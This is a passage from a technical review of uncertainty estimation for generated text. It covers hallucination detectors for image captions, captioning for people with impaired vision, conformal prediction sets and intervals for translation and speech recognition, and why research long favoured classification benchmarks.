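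The planted errors make the comparison less conclusive. LLaVA did not write these captions, so it may give a low probability to many correct words that it would not have chosen. The detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4's editing style. Adding the internal states of InternVL, a vision-language model, lowered the detector's F1 score for invented objects in captions from 0.68 to 0.58.

Park and colleagues also report the detector's expected calibration error (ECE) for objects in captions separately for hallucinated tokens (21.6%) and correct ones (0.1%). The first figure is hard to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated detector can have a high ECE on hallucinated tokens alone. If a detector gives each of 100 tokens a 20% chance of being hallucinated and 20 of them are, it is calibrated, but its error on those 20 is 80 percentage points.

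### Position, repetition and attention

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied errors that vision-language models themselves made when asked to describe an image in detail. They used CHAIR to label the objects in descriptions of 5,000 MS COCO images and trained a detector on half of them.

Earlier work had found that models attend more to the image when they write a correct object than when they write an invented one. Zohrabi and colleagues found the opposite for most positions in the text. Attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late, so averages over all positions misleadingly show less attention for invented objects.

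Suppose correct objects receive an average attention of 0.30 early in the caption and 0.10 late in it, while invented objects receive 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of the correct objects and 20% of the invented ones appear early, the overall averages are 0.26 for correct objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Correct objects then seem to receive more attention, although they receive less in both parts of the caption.

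HaloProbe therefore treats position and repetition separately from the model's internal signals. One network estimates g, the probability that an object is correct given only its position and how often the text mentions it. A second network estimates f from the attention of every part of the model to the image, the token probabilities, and the same facts about position and repetition. It trains on balanced data, in which correct and invented objects are equally common at each position and level of repetition, so it can't succeed by learning that late objects are usually wrong. Bayes' rule combines the two estimates:

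P(correct) = f g / (f g + (1 − f)(1 − g)).

If f is 0.4 and g is 0.9, as g might be for an object mentioned early and repeated in the text, the result is 0.86. If f is still 0.4 but g is 0.6, the result is 0.5.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested which signals mattered by replacing the others with random noise. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for descriptions by LLaVA-1.5.

| Signals available | AUROC |
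|---|---|
| Position and repetition | 81.7 |
| Position, repetition and token probabilities | 82.8 |
| Position, repetition and attention | 92.9 |
| Attention and token probabilities | 92.1 |
| All | 93.5 |

Token probabilities added at most about one point to the other signals, but the test did not measure how well they work alone. A detector with no information about the image still reached 81.7%. To see how much the full detector depended on regularities such as an object's position in the description, Zohrabi and colleagues selected invented objects that came early and correct objects that came late. Its accuracy on these was 62.3%, compared with 90.0% on ordinary descriptions. A detector trained without balanced data and a separate g reached 52.7%, close to guessing.

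They then marked the objects that HaloProbe classified as invented and had GPT-5 delete them from the description. The table gives percentages before and after deletion. F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with the share of real objects that the description mentions.

| Model | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6, 17.6 | 15.2, 5.2 | 75.1, 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8, 12.2 | 8.0, 4.3 | 74.6, 74.6 |
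| InternVL3.5 | 31.6, 16.6 | 8.7, 5.1 | 74.5, 75.7 |

The newer models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, hallucinated fewer objects than LLaVA-1.5, but at least a quarter of their descriptions still contained one. Deletion roughly halved these rates. Where F1 stayed the same, the edited descriptions must have covered fewer real objects, because deleting only hallucinated ones would have raised F1. Zohrabi and colleagues also used HaloProbe to choose among five continuations after every 20 tokens. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s from 52.0% to 25.2% without deletion, but generating the alternatives takes more computation.

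### Weighting words by their dependence on the image

A detector like HaloProbe needs labelled examples. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, instead adjust ordinary token entropy by giving more weight to words that depend on the image. Their method, VIG-TUQ, measures this dependence in two ways. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image, and it adds up the attention that each token gives to the image. The score is

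∑ w_l H_l,

where H_l is the entropy at position l and w_l combines the two measures. Suppose three tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and only the third names something in the image. Their mean is 0.40, but weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.73.

Hoche and colleagues tested the method with seven models on questions about images. On average, it raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.627 to 0.653 on general-knowledge questions and from 0.642 to 0.684 on medical ones. It took 1.37 seconds per answer, compared with 1.01 for plain entropy and about 5 for methods that compare several samples. The researchers chose the weights separately for each model and dataset. With one setting per model, the average AUROC gain was between 0.01 and 0.04.

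These gains may not carry over to captions. Attention to the image falls over a long description, so the attention weights would favour early words, while in HaloProbe's data hallucinated objects tend to appear late. Weighting also cannot reveal a confident error. Hoche and colleagues give the example of a blue orange, which a model may confidently describe as orange because oranges usually are. If the entropy of that word is near 0, the word adds almost nothing to the score, whatever its weight.

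### Captions for people with impaired vision

People who cannot check a caption against the picture depend most on its confidence score, and their photographs are often difficult to caption. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2023) uses VizWiz-Captions, a set of 39,000 photographs taken by people with impaired vision. About 41% of the photographs are blurred and 56% are badly framed. A captioner trained only on MS COCO scored 19.4 CIDEr on this set, compared with 60.5 for the same design trained on VizWiz.

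In one example, an ordinary captioner describes a medicine bottle as a bottle of seasoning with high confidence. To reduce such errors, researchers trained a captioner on each photograph together with a distorted copy, such as a blurred, cropped or rotated one, and rewarded it for making the same predictions for both.

Expected calibration error (ECE) was measured using translation edit rate, with a word counted as correct if it matched the closest human caption. The new captioner's ECE was similar to the ordinary captioner's on easy and medium photographs but 44% lower on hard ones, which only one or two of five people could caption.

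The improvement on hard photographs probably comes from lower confidence, since the captions were no closer to the references, with a single-word BLEU score of 34.5 for both captioners. Lower confidence is useful if the captions are wrong. But hard photographs have only one or two references, so the test is more likely to count a correct word as an error, which favours a less confident captioner.

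Yu and colleagues suggest withholding captions below a confidence threshold or expressing the doubt in words, but their examples show that correct and incorrect captions can have very similar confidence scores. The ordinary captioner gave a confidence of 0.47 to a correct caption of a pill bottle and 0.48 to a caption that misidentified washing-up liquid as green tea, so no threshold could keep the first and withhold the second. The new captioner gave 0.35 to a correct caption of the pill bottle and 0.31 to one that misidentified the washing-up liquid as a can of soda. A threshold of 0.33 would separate these two captions, but it would also let through a caption with a confidence of 0.35 that described a rug with no white in it as white and red.

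## Prediction sets and intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction takes a prediction method and a chosen error rate, and produces a set of answers that contains the right one at the corresponding rate, such as 90% of the time for a 10% error rate. A confidence threshold chosen by looking at a few known captions has no such guarantee for new images. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, stress that conformal prediction works with any underlying method, from nearest neighbours to ridge regression.

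### Prediction sets for a classifier

Suppose that a developer has a trained ship classifier and 99 further photographs with known labels, the calibration set. Each photograph gets a score that is high when its correct label looks surprising, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to that label. The threshold is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in ascending order, where n is the number of calibration examples, α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% target, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

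If that score is 0.8, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for "ship", 0.24 for "ferry" and 0.09 for "barge" gets the set {ship, ferry}.

The new photograph's correct label also has a score, which is still unknown. This score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. If its rank is 90 or lower, it does not exceed the threshold, so the set contains the correct label with a probability of 90%. *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva and Martins, 2023) gives the general lower bound on coverage as 1 − α and the upper bound as 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% here.

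The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that changing the order of the examples does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. Calibrating on daytime photographs and testing on nighttime ones violates it.

The 90% coverage is also an average over inputs. If clear and blurred photographs are equally common, the sets could contain the correct label for all the clear ones and only 80% of the blurred ones. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets too. The actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration examples, and about 1 point with 1,000, which Zerva and Martins consider a reasonable number. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets, so a poor score still produces valid sets, but they are large.

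### Why sentences need something else

A program can check three labels against a threshold, but it can't check every possible translation of a sentence. Even a list of the acceptable translations would be too long to read. Calibration is also difficult because it scores one correct answer per input, and a sentence has many good translations.

The vocabulary is small enough to check in full at each position, but the tokens of a sentence are not exchangeable. In "The ship leaves at nine", "nine" is likely because "at" comes before it. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) applies the standard method to next words despite this. It relies on a result that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − η when dependence between tokens fades with distance. According to the paper, η is hard to know or bound.

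### Sets of next tokens

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current situation. They first run the translation model on calibration sentences under teacher forcing and store the model's internal state and a score at every position. The score is the total probability of all tokens ranked at or above the correct one. If the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.5 and "sails" 0.25, and the correct token is "sails", the score is 0.75.

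At each step of a new translation, the program finds the 100 stored states nearest to the current one. It weights each by exp(−d²/τ), where d is the distance and τ a tuned constant, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores. The set then contains the most probable tokens whose running total stays within the threshold. The bound becomes

P(correct token in the set) ≥ 1 − α − ∑ w̃_i ε_i,

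where w̃_i is the normalised weight of a stored example and ε_i measures how much the distribution it came from differs from the current one. Nobody can compute ε_i in practice, so the bound gives no number. The weights also depend on the data, which the original proof does not allow. The formula is therefore better read as a reason to expect coverage near 90% than as a guarantee of it.

The table shows coverage and average set size (as a percentage of the vocabulary) for two sizes of the translation model M2M100, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability.

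| Model | Nucleus sampling | Conformal nucleus sampling | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, smaller | 92.1, 48 | 99.5, 94 | 83.3, 17 |
| German–English, larger | 83.4, 38 | 99.9, 99 | 88.7, 25 |
| Japanese–English, smaller | 92.6, 54 | 99.5, 96 | 84.7, 18 |
| Japanese–English, larger | 79.6, 42 | 100.0, 99 | 89.0, 30 |

Conformal nucleus sampling reached its coverage by including almost the entire vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour sets were much smaller but fell short of the target in all four cases. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that such sets could offer a human translator a choice of next words. But M2M100's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a set containing 17% of it would have more than 20,000 words or pieces of words.

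Set size is also an odd measure of uncertainty here. For the smaller German–English model, the sets tended to be slightly smaller where the entropy was higher (rank correlation −0.14), and adding noise to the model's internal states strengthened this correlation to −0.45. Ulmer and colleagues see it as an advantage that the sets do not simply follow the entropy, but they also propose set size as a possible measure of uncertainty. Used that way, set size would often conflict with the uncertainty implied by the model's own probabilities.

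Even exact 90% coverage per token would be a weak guarantee for a whole sentence. If errors were independent, the 20 prediction sets for a 20-token reference would all contain their correct tokens only about 12% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) continues this work on the trade-off between coverage and set size.

### Sets of sampled outputs

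*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates the sampling of outputs rather than working with the list of all possible outputs. The procedure draws outputs from the model one at a time and discards any whose similarity to an output already kept is above one threshold or whose estimated quality is below a second. It stops when the estimated confidence in the whole set reaches a third threshold.

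In a simplified case where each sample is acceptable with probability 0.3, independently of the others, six samples would contain an acceptable one 88% of the time and seven would 92% of the time. For a 90% target, the stopping rule should therefore stop the program at seven. In reality, the probability is unknown and differs between inputs, so the thresholds have to come from calibration data.

For each combination of thresholds, the program counts the calibration inputs whose prediction set contains no acceptable output. If the true failure rate were 10%, 4 or fewer failures in 100 sets would occur only 2.4% of the time, so a combination with 4 failures passes a test at the 5% level. A combination with 5 failures does not pass, because 5 or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time. Testing many combinations requires a stricter level for each.

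The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, a fraction of at least 1 − ε of new inputs get a prediction set that contains an acceptable output. Unlike the ordinary conformal guarantee, this one limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

Quach and colleagues tested it on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per input. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, the best stopping rules gave sets less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples, but on the longer texts a fixed number gave sets about as small.

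Quach and colleagues used an automatic check to decide which outputs were acceptable. A summary passed if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.35, so the guarantee covers word overlap with a reference summary rather than factual accuracy. The guarantee also requires the model to produce acceptable outputs often enough. OPUS-MT's samples were all masculine, so no stopping rule would have found "la mecánica" among them. If too many inputs are like this, no combination of thresholds passes, and their system abstains.

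*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes another method, which makes an output more generic until a correctness guarantee holds. This could suit captions, where "vehicle" can replace "car". In translation, replacing "at nine" with "in the morning" would reduce the risk of error but make the translation worse by losing detail.

*Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021) gives an early example for speech recognition. It uses a transcript of a TED talk in which a recogniser had marked some words as unknown. For each gap, a language model produces a set of candidates at 75% confidence, using the surrounding text but not the audio.

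In *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification* (2023), Ernez, Arnold and colleagues wanted speech recognition transcripts that pilots could rely on when receiving instructions from air traffic control. They used conformal risk control, which limits an expected loss instead of the chance of missing the right answer. The loss must not increase as the set grows, so the word error rate (WER) they control is presumably that of the best transcript in the set. On clean audiobooks, they guaranteed a WER below 2% at 80% confidence, but the sets averaged 29 transcripts, too many for a pilot to read. Their other algorithm marks uncertain words and found 90% of the wrong ones, which seems closer to what pilots need, provided that it does not also mark too many correct words.

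### Intervals around a translation's quality score

A quality score is a single number, so the prediction set can be an interval instead of a list of possible answers. The source sentences can also be exchangeable, even though the tokens within them are not. If an estimator predicts a rating ŷ with uncertainty δ, the calibration score is |y − ŷ| / δ, where y is the human rating. With a threshold of q, the interval runs from ŷ − qδ to ŷ + qδ. For example, if the prediction is 80, the uncertainty is 5 and the threshold is 2, the interval runs from 70 to 90.

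Zerva and Martins tested this with a version of COMET that uses references, on 16 language pairs. The table shows the share of human ratings that fell within intervals meant to cover 90% of them, for the estimators' original intervals, after a correction that minimises expected calibration error (ECE), and after conformal calibration. Widths are in standardised rating units.

| Source of the uncertainty | Original coverage (%) | After ECE correction (%) | After conformal calibration (%) | Final width |
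|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dropout runs | 23.8 | 66.6 | 90.0 | 2.63 |
| Ensemble of five | 29.1 | 66.2 | 91.3 | 3.07 |
| Variance predicted with the score | 82.2 | 68.3 | 89.9 | 2.30 |
| Separate model of the error | 86.2 | 66.1 | 89.9 | 2.49 |
| Quantile regression | 77.8 | – | 90.2 | 2.41 |

The ECE correction made two of the better methods worse, because a low average error over all confidence levels does not ensure the right coverage at 90%. Conformal calibration corrected the coverage of every method, but the intervals are wide. If ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an interval of width 3.3 centered on the mean would cover 90% of them without using any information about the translation.

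Coverage also differed widely between languages, which the average does not show. Across all methods and language pairs, it ranged from 78.6% to 99.1%. Zerva and Martins then computed a separate threshold for each language pair, which narrowed the range to 87.7–91.7%. The table gives examples for the dropout method.

| Language pair | One threshold for all (%) | Own threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 98.3 | 89.0 |
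| English–German | 97.1 | 90.2 |
| German–English | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Russian–English | 82.8 | 89.6 |
| Tamil–English | 80.9 | 90.1 |

The same remedy worked less well for bad translations, where a translation agency needs it most. With dropout, the intervals covered fewer than half of the human ratings that were 1.5 standard deviations or more below average. Grouping by quality raised this figure, but it stayed far below 90%. A sentence's language pair is known in advance, but its quality group has to be inferred from the estimator's own prediction, so a bad translation that the estimator scores too high ends up in the wrong group. The journal version by Zerva and Martins (2024) also reports uneven coverage by sentence length and syntactic complexity.

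Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, estimated translation quality without reference translations on the six language pairs that Fomicheva and colleagues had used. The method predicts a whole distribution of possible ratings, from which a user can read an interval or the probability that a translation falls below some standard. Its calibration error was between 1.1% and 2.1%, compared with 2.8% to 13.9% for intervals of fixed width. For Estonian, the average 90% interval spanned about 55 of the 100 points on the rating scale, wide enough to include both a translation with major mistakes and one that closely preserves the meaning. The method was no better than the baseline at finding the worst tenth of translations.

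These results depended on shuffling the data, so that calibration and test sentences came from the same mixture. On the original splits, the calibration error rose to between 1.6% and 4.0%, and the fixed-width baseline did better on three of the six pairs. The original splits are closer to what a translation agency faces with a new client, whose text may differ from the calibration data.

### Captions and unfamiliar images

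Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, control how often a program wrongly flags words in a caption. Their program hides words and measures how well the remaining caption matches the image. If the match improves without "dog", "dog" is probably wrong. They set the threshold for flagging a word so that at most 20% of flags should be false alarms.

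After calibration on captions with one wrong noun, the larger model had a false alarm share of 19.8% on similar captions and 19.1% on captions with a wider range of objects. The limit on false alarms thus held under a moderate change of domain. But it doesn't control how many errors the model finds. On the similar captions, the model located 51.4% of the wrong words, while the best method without such a limit located 83.6%.

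*BEiTScore++*, by Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), puts an interval around a caption's predicted rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A network predicts the median and builds the limits outwards from it. Each upper limit moves some fraction of the remaining distance towards 1, and each lower limit some fraction towards 0, so the limits can never cross. Conformal calibration then stretches the interval and adds a margin on both sides.

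The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for the smaller model, with the average width after calibration in brackets. For the last column, the researchers calibrated separately on 63 clusters of similar images and applied the most cautious result to all images.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After ordinary calibration (%) | After cautious calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICR | 61.5 | 86.9 (0.31) | 90.5 (0.34) |
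| Polaris | 34.2 | 97.0 (0.18) | 97.6 (0.21) |
| Nebula | 50.9 | 78.9 (0.34) | 85.6 (0.38) |
| Flickr8K-Expert, out of domain | 36.6 | 79.0 (0.23) | 82.8 (0.26) |
| Composite, out of domain | 43.8 | 59.2 (0.41) | 69.9 (0.45) |

Coverage on the three in-domain benchmarks ranged from 78.9% to 97.6%, although all three had contributed to training. A coverage guarantee for a mixture of data does not extend to each part of it, as the results for the language pairs had already shown. The cautious calibration helped everywhere, mainly because it widened the intervals. The remedy for translation instead gave each group its own threshold, which could also narrow the intervals where coverage was too high, as it was on Polaris.

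On Composite, the intervals were the widest in the table but still missed about four in ten ratings after ordinary calibration. The model's uncertainty increased on the unfamiliar captions, but not enough. A change in the inputs can also wrongly narrow the intervals. In a separate test with the larger model, moderate blur raised the median width from about 0.40 to 0.45, but strong blur narrowed the intervals because the model predicted with high confidence that the caption did not match the picture. Calibrating on rated captions from the new domain would restore exchangeability, but would require collecting human ratings there first.

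## Why classification received more research

Around 2020, researchers in translation and speech recognition described uncertainty in these tasks as neglected. Malinin and Gales wrote that most research on uncertainty had focused on unstructured tasks such as image classification. Wang and colleagues traced the study of calibration in classifiers to the 1990s, but wrote that calibration in generated sequences had "not been well studied". Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, still considered uncertainty a subject that language researchers had only recently taken up. These are judgements rather than counts of papers, and researchers have a reason to stress how little others have done. The task lists of general uncertainty benchmarks are one way to check these judgements.

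### What the benchmarks tested

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared uncertainty methods only on classification tasks, using images, text and online advertising data. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band et al., 2021) provides 83 ready-to-run experiments covering 19 methods and 9 tasks. Its datasets include photographs, eye scans, toxic comments and requests to a chatbot, but no translations, transcripts or captions.

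*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) aimed to test reliability broadly, using 10 types of task and 40 datasets of images and text. The text tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, detecting toxic comments, and identifying what a chatbot user wants. In the chatbot task, the model turns a request for dinner from Uber Eats into the three labels "FoodDelivery", "Uber" and "Order". This output is a sequence, but its length is fixed and each request has one correct answer. The text model had the encoder-decoder design common in translation, so Tran and colleagues could have tested it on translation.

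One of the field's founding papers did cover speech recognition. When Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the softmax baseline in 2016, they also tested it on a network that recognises speech sounds in English recordings. Softmax confidence separated recordings with added background noise from clean ones with an AUROC of 98% to 100%, and Chinese speech from the clean English recordings with an AUROC of 85%. Because this kind of network outputs a blank symbol at most moments, with high confidence, they left the blank out of the calculation.

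*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) did not test error detection on speech, because its test required each output to be either right or wrong, and a transcript can be slightly or badly wrong. The paper urged others to test on varied tasks and warned that results on images might not transfer. But the basic set of tests it suggested left out speech and used only handwritten digits, small photographs, film reviews and tweets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says that its baseline was still hard to beat.

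### Older work under other names

Speech researchers had studied the problem since at least the 1990s, under the name "confidence measures". Hendrycks and Gimpel cite a 1997 paper on such measures by Williams and Renals, and a 2010 paper by Yu, Li and Deng on how to calibrate them. The 2010 paper appeared seven years before Guo and colleagues' study of calibration in neural classifiers. Translation researchers worked on "quality estimation", which WMT still tests every year. Someone searching for "uncertainty" could easily have missed both bodies of work.

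Malinin and Gales knew this work and cite speech papers from as early as 2000, one co-written by Gales, and a translation paper from 2009. They thought researchers had neglected a narrower topic, general methods that apply to any sequence task and need no labelled errors. Earlier researchers had mostly trained a separate error detector for each task.

Some studies had also applied general methods to translation. Malinin and Gales name four from 2018 to 2020, three of which used dropout, but they knew of none for autoregressive speech recognisers. It is therefore fair to say that general methods were neglected, although researchers had tried to find the errors in translations and transcripts.

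Researchers also had reasons to want an alternative to trained detectors. Training a detector requires a label for every token, and these labels are noisy. A detector cannot distinguish errors caused by the task itself from errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. It can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, just as the original system can. In later speech experiments, which support the last objection, confidence modules trained on audiobooks ranked words in volunteers' recordings less accurately than plain softmax did. These objections matter less to a translation agency that has plenty of rated translations of the kind of text it handles.

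### Computing cost

An ensemble requires several trained models, and *Shifts* names the computation and memory this takes as a drawback. In *Plex*, Tran and colleagues tested ensembling in both stages of training for their image models, using up to 4 billion images. They tested it only in the final stage for their text models because they lacked the computing power to do more.

Within classification, too, researchers preferred small experiments. According to *Shifts*, most work used small tables or images, and few studies used the harder variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) adds that testing on real-world data was not standard. Translation was thus one of many demanding tasks that researchers tended to avoid.

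The computation needed to train several models can explain why ensembles were rare in translation, but not why simple calibration tests came so late. Many methods need only one model, and Kumar and Sarawagi measured calibration on six translation models that others had already trained and published. Even ensembles need not be large. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 members on small photographs and found that 5 gave most of the benefit, and Malinin and Gales needed about 5 for translation.

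### Labels and exact calculation

Hendrycks and Gimpel left error detection out of their 2016 speech experiment and gave labels as the reason, which is direct evidence that labels mattered. But detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't require judging the output, and they had shown that it worked on speech. Four years later, Malinin and Gales still knew of no study of this for autoregressive speech recognisers.

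Speech recognition has clearer labels than translation. If unclear labels had been the main obstacle, researchers would probably have applied general methods to speech first, yet the four earlier studies all concern translation. Speech researchers may have felt less need for new methods because older recognisers already provided word posteriors.

Image labels also have problems, since people disagree about what some photographs show. Tran and colleagues used this disagreement as a test, comparing the model's probabilities with how individual raters in an earlier project had split on ImageNet photographs. They had two image datasets with such ratings and none for text. An equivalent test for translation would need many human translations of every sentence, which would cost far more than asking several people to choose a label.

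The entropy of a translation model's output is a sum over far too many sentences to compute, which Malinin and Gales call the key challenge. They also say that earlier studies of translation ignored it, so it evidently did not deter those researchers. Classification also involves an impossible calculation, because an exact Bayesian treatment of a neural network would average over every possible setting of its weights. Researchers developed approximations, and Ovadia and colleagues compared several of them. Approximations for sentences need not take much computation, and some take no more than ordinary beam search with an ensemble.

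*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) reports that generative language models still have no widely accepted framework for uncertainty of the kind that classification has. Two studies of translation may therefore measure different quantities and call both "uncertainty". This makes it hard to build on earlier results and may have slowed research.

### Test sets for unfamiliar inputs

Image researchers had a large supply of ready-made test sets. Ovadia and colleagues used 80 previously published distortions, consisting of 16 types, such as blur, at 5 strengths each. Blurring a picture of a ship doesn't change what it shows, so the original labels remain valid. *Plex* used 19 shifted test sets for images but only 7 for text, 3 of which Tran and colleagues had to build themselves.

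Suitable data also existed for sequence tasks. The 2016 speech experiment took its noise from Aurora-2, a collection published in 2000. Moderate noise doesn't change the correct transcript, just as blur doesn't change an image's label. For translation, the MTNT dataset was full of slang, profanity, emojis and mixed languages. WMT used it to test robustness, but according to *Shifts*, uncertainty researchers had not used it to test the detection of unfamiliar text. This suggests that the gap in research came from the separation between research communities as well as the supply of data.

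*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) used only the weather part of the *Shifts* dataset, which was released that same year, and left translation as a possible extension. The weather data are numbers in a table, and models for them take much less compute to train than a translation model.

Ulmer adds that most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little text to train on. This seriously hinders work on those languages, but it doesn't explain the lack of work on English and German. Convenience seems the best overall explanation. Small-image classification had simple labels, freely available distorted copies of the images, and models that took little compute, so a small team could test a new method in a way that others could repeat. Sequence tasks rarely offered all of these advantages together, though each was available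 for some task.

### Short questions as the new standard test

Interest in uncertainty has grown with the use of large language models. Goloburda and colleagues attribute this growth to the models' tendency to state falsehoods. Researchers now usually test uncertainty methods on short factual questions. Kang and colleagues call short answers a standard setting for judging these methods. Liang and colleagues describe their three question sets as standard, and *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) describes its two main sets as commonly adopted.

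The reason is similar to the one from 2016. Santilli and colleagues chose questions with single answers because correctness is easier to define for them than for translations or summaries, which even people struggle to judge objectively. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the same simplification in its mathematics. It assumes that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning and that the model's uncertainty is only about which meaning is correct, just as a classifier's uncertainty is assumed to be only about which label is correct.

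Other recent papers vary the format more than the task. *SeSE* (2025) uses five sets of short questions and two sets of longer texts about subjects from Wikipedia. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) uses twelve datasets of questions, factual statements and mathematics problems. *UNCLE* (2025) describes uncertainty in long texts as under-explored and pairs about 4,000 questions that need long answers with more than 20,000 that need short ones. Translation does appear in *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025).

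The table sorts these and other works from 2025 and 2026 by the tasks on which they test uncertainty methods.

| Tasks | Number | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 6 | Liang and colleagues; Matta and colleagues; *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*; *UNCLE*; Santilli and colleagues; Goloburda and colleagues |
| Questions with mathematics, factual statements or longer factual texts | 3 | *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*; *SeSE*; Kang and colleagues |
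| Questions and summaries | 1 | *Clustered Self-Assessment* |
| Questions, translation and other tasks | 4 | Vazhentsev and colleagues; *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*; *Decoding Uncertainty*; *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* |
| Translation, mathematics and summaries | 1 | Vashurin and colleagues |

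Fourteen of the fifteen papers use question answering, five use translation, and none uses speech recognition or image captioning. The fifteen are not a random sample. Most study models that only read and write text, so the absence of speech and captions is less surprising than the small share that use translation. For models that also take images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on twelve models. It groups results by the expected length of the answer and reports the models' accuracy, which suits questions better than captions.

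Tests with short questions have thus taken over much of the role that image classification once had. But an answer is still a sequence, so these tests reveal problems with length, wording and sampling that an image classifier never has. Translation is also a regular part of LM-Polygraph, the shared software from which Vazhentsev and colleagues took their eight datasets. Two of the eight cover translation, but only from major European languages into English.

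Results on questions may not carry over to translation, because the ranking of methods can change completely when an input has several correct outputs, as most sentences do in translation. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* does give some reason to think they could, since it found that data uncertainty in translation lay between that of multiple-choice questions and that of questions with free-form answers.

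Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 methods. On questions with one correct answer, the best was Semantic Density, which combines token probabilities with how similar sampled answers are in meaning. Its prediction rejection ratio was 64% on those questions but 39% on questions with several correct answers, where it ranked eleventh. Asking the model to state its confidence dropped from second place to last. A sentence usually has several correct translations, so a translation agency that chose its method by the single-answer results could end up with one of the worst for its work.
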